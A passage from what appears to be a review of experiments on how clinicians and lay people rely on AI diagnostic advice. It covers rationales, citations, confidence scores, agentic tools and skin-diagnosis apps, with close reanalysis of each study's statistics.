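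In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), more than 300 medical professionals worked on tasks such as reading knee MRI scans and heart tracings, and all of them made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by an average of only 2 percentage points. Rejecting right advice was more common than accepting wrong advice, and more damaging. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so the order may not explain these results.

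Recording the clinician's first judgment also lets a hospital count how often the software changes a right answer into a wrong one. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review from October 2026, recommends storing the first decision, the AI's result and the final decision for this purpose.

### Forcing people to think, or helping them check

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. The participants were members of the public who chose ingredients to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

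Participants in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw only a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some. People least liked the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Busy clinicians might find a way around a compulsory wait or stop using the software, so the result with volunteers choosing ingredients may be close to the best one can expect from clinicians.

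Making the AI's answer easier to check could avoid some of these problems. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) describes an interface that retrieves chest X-rays from earlier patients with the diagnosis the AI proposes. The clinician compares them with the new X-ray and has to recognise the same condition in both. If the retrieved images look nothing like the patient's, the clinician has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. Clinicians' accuracy rose, particularly among radiologists who were unsure of their own answer. The method depends on correctly labelled images and a clinician who can recognise the condition. In Prinster's experiment, comparison images were the weaker kind of explanation when the advice was right, so their benefit probably depends on how the interface uses them.

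### Showing uncertainty

Showing clinicians a model's confidence would help if that confidence were lower when the model was wrong. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), 28 health professionals judged images for breast cancer. High confidence scores raised their trust but led them to over-rely on the AI, which made their diagnoses less accurate. Low scores made them agree with the AI less and take longer. The extra time is worthwhile only if low scores tend to coincide with the model's errors, and showing a high score alongside an error makes the error more dangerous.

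*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found a more favourable result. Participants became less accurate after seeing a heat map, and their accuracy recovered when they then saw the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. But the two appeared together, so the diagnosis alone could have caused the recovery.

### Training the users

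Most of Jabbour's participants didn't know about demographic bias, so teaching clinicians how AI fails might help. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared two short tutorials for 20 radiologists who assessed nodules on lung scans. One tutorial gave information about the system, and the other encouraged them to reflect on it. Both improved the radiologists' understanding of the system, but the number of assessments they changed after seeing its advice didn't differ significantly between the tutorials, or between radiologists who saw explanations and those who saw only the output. With 20 participants, the study could have missed small or moderate effects, and it had no group without a tutorial.

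Longer courses take more of clinicians' time and may still leave them vulnerable to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had taken a course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, still diagnosed less accurately when some of a language model's advice was wrong. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

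## Experiments with written explanations and citations from language models

Language models usually give their advice and reasons together, so a doctor who asks for a diagnosis also reads an argument for it. The text may give her more to check than a heat map, since she can compare each statement with the patient's file or follow a citation to its source, but it may also simply persuade her. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

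*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model made physicians' diagnoses less accurate. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

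After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The trial did not vary the explanations, so it can't show whether they made the errors more or less convincing.

### Step-by-step rationales

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments in all. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a standard answer with one diagnosis and little or no justification, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason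 for each, or a chain-of-thought explanation.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | |
| Standard answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | +12.2 |

Only the rationales led to significantly better results than working without AI. Results with rationales were also 7.2 points higher than with standard answers, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

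Part of that difference may come from more accurate diagnoses rather than from the explanations. When asked to explain itself step by step, GPT-4 changed some of its diagnoses and got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so if the two formats were otherwise right on the same cases, the extra correct diagnosis could have added up to 4.5 points to the group's accuracy.

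Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. Rationales still did better in a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But the researchers found no significant benefit from rationales when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with rationales, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with standard answers and 77.6% without AI. The percentages and group sizes imply that only eight of the 20 cases remained, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

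The researchers object that the comparison also excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. That is true, but in many of those cases the formats gave advice of different quality, and the comparison was meant to remove such differences. A cleaner experiment would give the same diagnosis in every format for each case and change only the text around it.

The rationales were also longer than the standard answers, averaging 189 words compared with 63. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the length of the advice, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time they took, the advantage of rationales over standard answers shrank to 2.5 points. This adjustment may remove too much, because a rationale could help by making a radiologist spend longer on the case. The reasons probably helped somewhat, but it is very uncertain from this experiment how much.

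### Whether rationales expose errors

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to radiologists using the reasoning to judge the advice. They measured adherence as the share of cases in which a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, and counted every other case as an override.

| GPT-4's advice | Adherence, standard answer | Adherence, list of five | Adherence, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
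| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists were much better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when given rationales than when given lists. But rationales did not make errors easier to spot than standard answers, which gave only a diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists overrode the advice 69.6% of the time with rationales and 69.4% with standard answers.

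The rationales may have made correct diagnoses more convincing, even when the reasoning was faulty. Radiologists followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with an incorrect rationale, against 81.2% of those that came with an incorrect standard explanation. This helped accuracy in this experiment, but it doesn't suggest that radiologists scrutinised the reasoning closely. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format. Nobody recorded the radiologists' initial answers, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated.

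The result for lists is more surprising. The right diagnosis was first or second on the list in 16 of the 20 cases, so the lists contained it as often as the rationales gave it, yet radiologists with lists did 9.7 points worse. They seem to have accepted the first item too readily. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. That could explain the cases where the right diagnosis was missing, but not those where it was second. Doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves, so a designer might well have expected this format to work best. The radiologists rated the formats as similarly helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

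*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tests more directly whether reasons undo the effect of a bad answer. Physicians gave a diagnosis, answered again after seeing a language model's answer, and could revise once more after seeing the model's chain of thought and analysis. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

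The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio at the last stage running from about 7 to nearly 7,000. But the physicians were also far more likely to rate the model negatively when its answer was biased. They apparently noticed that something was wrong, yet their diagnoses still did not improve. A physician can recognise a bad answer without knowing the right one, especially for a disease they have rarely seen.

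*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University, describes a 2026 study in which AI explanations affected clinicians and lay people differently.

### The layout of the reasons

A developer can also present the same reasons in different layouts. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four layouts with 22 general practitioners, who diagnosed lung conditions using a prototype chatbot that explained its suggestions. The researchers made the chatbot's suggestions wrong more often in some blocks of cases than in others.

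| Layout | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |

The layout had no significant effect on accuracy. This result is weak evidence about harder cases, because the doctors chose from only three diagnoses and were nearly always right. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation.

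The layouts differed more in how quickly doctors worked with them and how much doctors trusted them. Doctors trusted the table least, though they were fastest with it and about as accurate as with the other layouts. They trusted highlighted text most, and eight of the 22 preferred it, partly because they knew the format from other chatbots. Familiarity is a good reason to choose a layout, since it makes reading easier, but it isn't evidence that the content is correct.

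Trust depended more on the AI's reliability than on its layout. Average trust was 4.66 with the more reliable AI and 2.72 with the less reliable one. Doctors also took longer with the less reliable AI, particularly when it used decision trees, for which the average time rose from 79 to 107 seconds. Chu and colleagues think the doctors may have been checking its suggestions. If so, seeing the AI make mistakes led them to check, as the intensive-care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues would have predicted.

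### Citations that seem to support the answer

Unlike a rationale, a citation provides evidence from outside the model. If the cited passage establishes the answer, the physician can rely on the passage without trusting the model. In the 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, the assistant that searches guidelines and textbooks, and judged whether each cited passage supported it before having the chance to revise their own answer.

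Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The gain was much larger than that of the dermatologists in Küper's study, whose AI gave no explanations, but Küper's participants judged pictures of moles, while Chanda's answered multiple-choice questions whose answers are often in a textbook.

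The study can't show how much of the gain came from the citations, since every physician saw both the answer and the sources. Some might have corrected their mistakes by thinking again, or by reading the same passages without an AI answer.

What physicians did with the advice depended strongly on whether they thought at least one citation supported it:

| | A citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
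|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted when the physician was wrong (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right answer kept when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians were right to treat supportive citations as a good sign. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was correct 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But physicians were worse at distinguishing right from wrong advice when they found a supportive citation. They followed 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice in those cases, a gap of 12 percentage points. When no citation seemed supportive, they followed 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points.

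A cited passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. For example, a guideline might say that a drug works well for a skin disease, when the question is about a pregnant patient who shouldn't take it. A physician who checks only whether the passage mentions the drug could miss the problem. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation can be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

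The drop in resistance from 92% to 34.8% calls for caution, partly because the rates are based on only 25 and 23 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 79% to 100% for the first rate and 17% to 53% for the second. They don't overlap, so some difference is likely, but it could be considerably smaller than 57 points.

The researchers also did not assign the supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician already inclined to change her mind may have read the passage generously, so her rating could be a result of the persuasion instead of its cause. Chanda and colleagues reminded physicians above every rating to judge the support separately from the answer, but people may not be able to do that. A question with a tempting wrong answer could also lead to both a plausible citation and a change of mind.

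An experiment could settle this by attaching different passages to the same answers. Some physicians would see a passage that proves the answer, some a passage on the same topic that doesn't prove it, some one that contradicts it, and some no passage. Chanda and colleagues propose essentially this design, with both right and wrong answers.

The way the study presented its sources may also have affected the result. CORA's language model highlighted sentences relevant to the question, without access to the answer it had chosen. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, but in practice a doctor would usually see that a passage came from a respected guideline. That might make her even less likely to question whether the passage fits the patient.

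These physicians did not do better than CORA alone. In the 219 decisions where either the physician or CORA was right at first and the other was wrong, the physicians ended up right 141 times, but they would have been right 171 times if they had always adopted CORA's answer. They rejected right advice 61 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice 17 times. If citations count as the checkable explanations that Fok and Weld recommend, this result conflicts with their theory, which predicts that people who can check an AI's answers will do better than the AI alone.

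This doesn't refute the theory, because most of these citations probably didn't make checking easy. A guideline passage usually supports one step of an argument and the physician must supply the rest, whereas a path through a maze proves that the maze has a solution. Physicians found only 60.6% of the individual citations supportive, and automated checks of other models have also found many claims that the cited sources don't support.

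### Advice split into separate claims

If a citation covers only part of an answer, a developer can check the answer in parts. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that splits a language model's answer into short claims, checks each one against a collection of medical guidelines, corrects claims that fail and links each to the most relevant passages. A recommendation for chemotherapy might become separate claims about the tumour's stage, the drug and the dose. A doctor can then read the passages linked to a claim she doubts instead of a whole guideline.

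*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of display in a randomised trial of cancer treatment advice with 356 clinicians. The share who expressed trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%, an unusually large change. This shows that clinicians found the display persuasive and is a good reason to expect that they would use such a system.

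But the main outcome was trust, not correct decisions. A single percentage doesn't show whether clinicians came to trust only the good recommendations more, which would be desirable, or whether their trust in bad ones rose just as much, which would be dangerous. Laxar's chart of random values also seemed to raise trust.

The checking program gives clinicians some reason to trust the answers more. Vladika and colleagues report that it improved answers by up to 40% overall and detected 50% of hallucinations (false statements the model had made up), which means it missed the other half. A clinician who saw links beside every claim might reasonably assume that the program had checked them all successfully, and would then be less suspicious of the false statements it missed than if nobody had mentioned checking.

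A recommendation can also be wrong even when every claim in the answer is true. An answer may state the tumour's stage correctly and quote the right guideline for it, but leave out the patient's failing kidneys, which rule out the recommended drug. A check for missing citations would not catch this, because no claim mentions the kidneys.

*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes a randomised evaluation of UroBot, a urology chatbot that puts references inside its answers and shows previews of the source text. The previews are useful because a doctor can check a claim without leaving the page. To find out whether they also lead to better treatment, a trial would need to include some wrong answers.

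### Models that search and use tools

Some language models search the literature, use medical calculators or examine parts of an image before they answer. Developers call these systems agentic. If the screen shows each search and its result, the physician sees part of what the model did, as well as its account of its reasoning.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with a pulse of 194 and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment for her heart rhythm. With tools, it first considered adenosine, then looked up whether the drug was safe for people with asthma, found a guideline that warned against it and recommended verapamil instead. A physician who read the second answer could check the patient's history for asthma and the guideline for the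 warning.

In one study, three physicians compared answers on 315 cases from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. They did not know which model had produced which answer. They judged the reasoning of o3 with tools more trustworthy in 84.1% of all cases and 89.6% of treatment cases. Literature and guideline citations were the main reason in 44.9% of the cases where they preferred it. Other reasons were that the model pointed to the relevant part of an image (26.0%) or corrected itself (24.9%).

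Physicians did not always welcome more reasoning. In 21 of the 50 cases where they rejected the reasoning of the version with tools, that version repeated searches without getting closer to a diagnosis. In another 15, it found relevant literature but misapplied it. The second failure resembles the one in Chanda's study, except that here the physicians noticed it.

Yan and colleagues report over-reliance on 23.9% of wrong answers with tools and 27.4% without. Physicians ranked the three models' answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, and the study counted any wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance. One answer had to come first even when all three were wrong, so the top-ranked answer may only have been the least bad. The figures therefore don't measure how often physicians followed wrong advice.

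The ranking also affects the opposite error, distrusting a right answer. A right answer that came second counted as wrongly distrusted, even if the answer ranked first was also right. This may explain much of the difference between the version with tools (4.6%) and the version without (52.9%).

The physicians' rankings followed accuracy quite well. They ranked the version with tools first in 105 of the 110 cases it answered correctly and in 49 of the 205 it got wrong. But that version was right only 34.9% of the time, and the physicians compared finished answers without first making their own decision. The study is good evidence that they prefer reasoning with citations and visible tools, but weak evidence about how such reasoning would affect their patients.

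### Older models and rarer errors

The models in these experiments are all older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and they made many mistakes.

| Study | Model | How often the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4, February 2024 version | 75% to 80%, or 65% for the first item in a list |
| Physicians trained in AI | ChatGPT-4o | errors planted in half the cases for one group |
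| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with CORA's search | about 86% on the questions eligible for the study |
| Yan and colleagues | o3 with tools | 34.9% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the models because the questions differed so much in difficulty. Chanda and colleagues did compare models on the same questions. They chose Llama-4 Scout for their physicians because a clinic can run it on its own computers, which matters for patient data. GPT-5 is newer than Llama-4 Scout, though no longer among the newest models. With CORA's search, it answered 93.0% of the exam questions correctly. On harder, open-ended questions from recent case reports, Llama scored 62.2% and GPT-5 scored 80.5%, so GPT-5 made about half as many errors.

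Better models still make mistakes on difficult decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a 42% "capability boundary" in cancer care and attributes it to real failures by the models. Two oncologists checked a sample of the automated scoring and agreed with all nine "incorrect" verdicts in it.

The percentages from these experiments therefore don't apply to a newer model, since the overall effect of advice depends on how often it is right. Physicians may well still accept wrong answers with plausible citations, because that tendency concerns how they read. A better model might even strengthen the tendency if its remaining errors are subtler and its citations more relevant.

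In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians rate case analyses by language models and compared the ratings with the models' scores on medical benchmarks. Models with higher scores seemed more capable to the physicians, but each further improvement in the score made less difference, so physicians may not notice how much a model has improved. Newer products may also give users less information about how they produce their answers. Yan and colleagues used o3 instead of GPT-5 because GPT-5 hid the details of its tool use.

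How much a doctor's check helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a doctor rejects 70% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, roughly as the radiologists in Spitzer's study did when given rationales. Assume, generously, that she finds the right answer whenever she rejects wrong advice, and that she is wrong whenever she rejects right advice.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model right in 800 | Model right in 950 |
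|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 140 | 35 |
| Right advice rejected | 80 | 95 |
| Effect of her check | 60 more correct answers | 60 fewer correct answers |

The same checking by the doctor improves the weaker model's answers but makes the stronger model's worse. In this example, checking stops helping once the model is right more than 87.5% of the time. For checking to help with the stronger model, the doctor would have to reject fewer than 4% of its right answers, so an explanation that only made her more suspicious would do harm.

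*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. Spitzer and colleagues likewise report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

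The example is an argument against asking doctors to check every answer with equal care. If a model is wrong once in 50 answers, a doctor has to examine the citations for 50 answers on average to find one error, and she is unlikely to keep reading them closely. But it is not a good argument for removing the doctor, because it counts all errors equally. A rare wrong dose that kills a patient matters more than several rejected suggestions that would have made little difference. Written cases also give the model all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient may know something that nobody has entered in the record.

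Chanda and colleagues suggest more selective designs, in which the software could warn the physician when its search found little relevant evidence, or show whether a passage proves the answer or only concerns the same subject. It could also require an explicit check before a physician changes her own answer. In their study, this check would have applied to at least 133 of the 736 decisions, including all 23 in which a physician gave up a correct answer. It would not have caught mistakes that the physician and the model shared from the start.

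## Experiments with patients and the public

Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole usually can't check its reasons against knowledge of the disease, as a doctor can, so the reasons themselves may convince him. Researchers have tested this mostly with photographs of other people's skin and with imaginary illnesses. They have measured diagnoses, ratings and intentions, which are only a rough guide to what people do about their own health.

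### Telling moles from melanomas

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of advice in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In their experiment, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half the photographs were of melanomas, and half were of dark skin. The AI classified ten of each person's photographs correctly and two incorrectly.

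The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one kind of advice:

- the AI's answer and its confidence;
- the answer with a Grad-CAM heat map;
- the answer with three similar images that had the same diagnosis;
- the answer with a written rationale.

An image model produced all the answers. GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures, wrote the rationales, but its task was only to justify the answer it was given, even a wrong one. This makes the comparison cleaner than in Spitzer's study of radiologists, where GPT-4's diagnoses changed with the format. The rationales also don't show how the image model reached its answers, because GPT-4V played no part in producing those answers.

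| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. Written rationales produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Columbia University's account of the published article gives nearly the same figures for these, about 13% and 21%. Both the gain and the loss were roughly half again as large with rationales as with the AI's answer alone. This pattern would be expected if rationales made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell when it was right.

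The differences between formats are less certain than the effect of the AI itself. After statistical adjustment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 4.8 points more with a rationale than without one (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four formats.

The gains also depended on the AI being accurate. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, rationales would lower their accuracy by about 4 points and bare answers by 3. Neither would help unless the AI was right more than about 60% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people improved because they relied on the models, and that her team happened to be able to train very good ones for this task.

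With AI, participants correctly identified harmless moles about 11 percentage points more often. Half the photographs showed melanomas and overall accuracy rose by about 6 points, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about one point. The AI therefore mainly prevented false alarms. This spares people worry and unnecessary appointments, but someone checking a mole at home presumably cares most about not missing a cancer.

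The AI also narrowed the gap in lay people's accuracy between light and dark skin from 3.2 to 1.7 points. This was because the researchers had trained the model to perform about equally well on both, not because of the explanations. In an earlier experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, an AI that was right only 47% of the time widened the gap among primary care physicians.

### Why the wrong rationales were convincing

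The rationales seldom described a warning sign that was absent. More often, they cited one that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the rationale cited the mismatch between its two halves. Before the test, the researchers had taught participants the usual signs of melanoma, including asymmetry and an irregular border. But many harmless moles are a little asymmetrical, and a beginner doesn't know how much asymmetry should cause concern.

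Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, lay people did about 12 points better with poor written rationales than with poor heat maps, and about 9 points better than with poor sets of similar images. Zewe reports that lay people found vague or generic rationales more convincing. When the AI was wrong, rationales also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

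Xu and colleagues suggest that apps for the public might use similar images instead of written rationales, because images encourage people to compare. Their own results give this idea only limited support, since similar images misled people less than rationales did but slightly more than the answer alone. One likely reason is that the system retrieved only images with the diagnosis it had chosen, so if it wrongly diagnosed melanoma, it showed three melanomas. To check the answer, a person also needs to see harmless moles that look like their own. One display in the strep throat experiment offered this kind of comparison by including throats with the opposite diagnosis.

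### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

The same study included 153 primary care physicians, who had a much harder task. They saw a photograph with no medical history and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Most cases were of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma, and the rest were drawn from 30 others. The AI was correct in about four out of five cases.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three suggestions was right 16.1% of the time. AI raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. First diagnoses improved most when the AI gave only its answer (25.8 points) and least when it gave a written rationale (17.7 points), the reverse of the result for lay people. But the confidence interval for this difference runs from 20.7 points worse with rationales to 4.4 points better, so chance could easily explain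 it.

Wrong advice did not significantly change the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them, because a physician already has a diagnosis in mind and uses the explanation to test it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the physicians had very few right answers to lose. They gave about 380 first diagnoses in cases where the AI was wrong. If they were right as often as in the other cases, only about 44 of these were right before they saw the advice, or 11 for each format. Among lay people given rationales, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 21 points from about 70%, a loss of roughly three in ten right answers. The same proportional loss among physicians would have lowered their accuracy by only 3.5 points, or about three answers for each format, which is too small a change for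 the experiment to detect reliably.

Accuracy also doesn't capture most of the ways wrong advice could have influenced physicians. Suppose a physician mistakes Lyme disease for ringworm, then changes her answer to eczema because the AI suggests it. Her score stays the same because both answers were wrong. To measure this effect, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

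The physicians were cautious with correct advice too. With AI, their first diagnoses were correct about 33% of the time, although the AI was correct in 80% of cases of the four main conditions. They therefore put its diagnosis first in at most about 40% of the cases where it was correct, though they often listed it second or third. People who hesitate over this much correct advice will also resist some wrong advice, even if they are not good at telling the two apart.

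However, recognising a disease is easier than recalling its name, so a physician who couldn't name a rash might still see that the AI's suggestion fitted it. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is better evidence for the value of experience than the comparison with lay people, who had a different task, choosing between two answers.

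However, part of the evidence about students comes from counting "deferential" participants, whom Xu and colleagues define as those who were wrong every time the AI was wrong. Someone may meet this definition simply because the cases are hard. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time without AI advice has a 78% chance of getting both of two cases wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, but some of these students may have known less dermatology.

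The same difficulty affects the finding that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Without AI, deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time, and the rest 72.5%. Some of this difference comes from how deference was defined, because people who are worse at the task are more likely to get both of the AI's wrong cases wrong, whether or not they follow it.

Experience may well protect physicians somewhat, but this experiment is only weak evidence of that. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment had many more correct answers that wrong suggestions could change, and those suggestions still often misled them.

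Written rationales did have one benefit for the physicians. With a rationale, the more confident physicians also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). Physicians whose confidence reflects their accuracy know better when to refer a patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more in primary care than naming the disease.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

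Half of the participants in each group gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The other half saw the photograph and the AI's answer together, then reconsidered after the researchers hid the AI's answer. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for lay people or physicians.

A larger share of participants were deferential when the AI's answer came first. The increase among lay people averaged 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Among physicians who saw written rationales it was 19 points, which the Columbia University researchers present as the weak point in the physicians' firewall. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so the increase amounts to roughly four people. Given that and how the study defined deference, the result justifies little more than a larger experiment. Asking people to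 commit to an answer before they see the AI's may still be sensible, although in Fogliato's study it made veterinary radiologists agree less with the AI's advice both when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Whether language models should show their reasoning

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that developers should discourage people from asking language models for reasons. Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment. They accept that step-by-step reasoning can make a model's answers more accurate, but object to presenting it to users as an explanation.

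They argue that phrases such as "I initially assumed" or "on reconsidering the evidence" make a program seem to think, so people come to see it as a possible judge of difficult questions. In their view, this alone doesn't make people defer to it, because people wouldn't ask just anyone who can think to work out a drug dose. People defer when they also believe the program knows more than they do, and computers' reputation for precision encourages this belief. Together, the two impressions can give a program an expert's authority without the track record to justify it.

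Lack and colleagues also warn that people generalise too readily. A patient who has seen a chatbot interpret a blood test well may assume that it can assess chest pain. This assumption would often be reasonable for a human doctor, whose training covers both tasks, but a model's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

Users can check a model's reasons more easily if it cites its sources, but they may rarely do so. Lack and colleagues cite a 2026 study of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, in which fewer than 1% of searchers clicked a link to the source. The study recorded what people did, which makes it more useful than a survey. It does not show that the rest believed the summary, since many may not have cared enough about the question to check. But it gives little reason to expect patients to open a medical guideline.

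The skin experiment fits part of this argument, because the written rationales were the most persuasive format and made errors more harmful. But they also led to the largest overall gain in accuracy, so the lay participants would probably have been slightly less accurate without them. The experiment also didn't test whether the human style of the writing caused these effects. Researchers could test this by giving one group reasons in the first person and another group the same reasons as an impersonal list.

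Xu proposes that such tools instead help patients arrive at an appointment with a record of what they have noticed, what is still uncertain and what they want to ask. This would leave the diagnosis to someone who can examine them. The participants in Xu's experiment did not use a tool of this kind, so its effects are unknown.

### A skin app compared with a web search

In a 2026 trial in JAMA Dermatology, Google researchers tested a more realistic tool, since most people who look up a rash don't start with two possible answers. The 2,345 participants looked at photographs and medical histories from real cases and imagined that the problem was their own (Sayres and Liu, 2026, *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*). All of them had looked for information about a skin concern in the previous year (Practical Dermatology, 2026, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic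 Accuracy in Survey Study*).

One group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. Another used a prototype app that listed three to seven possible conditions from an AI, with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment. A third group used the same app, but a panel of dermatologists chose the conditions, to show how people would do with a nearly perfect AI. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) gives the exact results for naming the condition.

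| | Web search or other usual tools | App with AI's list | App with dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41.2% | 62.3% | |
| Named the right condition | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Chose a suitable next step | about 60% | no significant change | about 63% |

The app almost tripled the share of participants who named the right condition. Among those who named any condition, the share who were right rose from about 19% to 37%. But because fewer people said they didn't know, the share of all participants who named a wrong condition also rose, from 33.3% to 39.5%.

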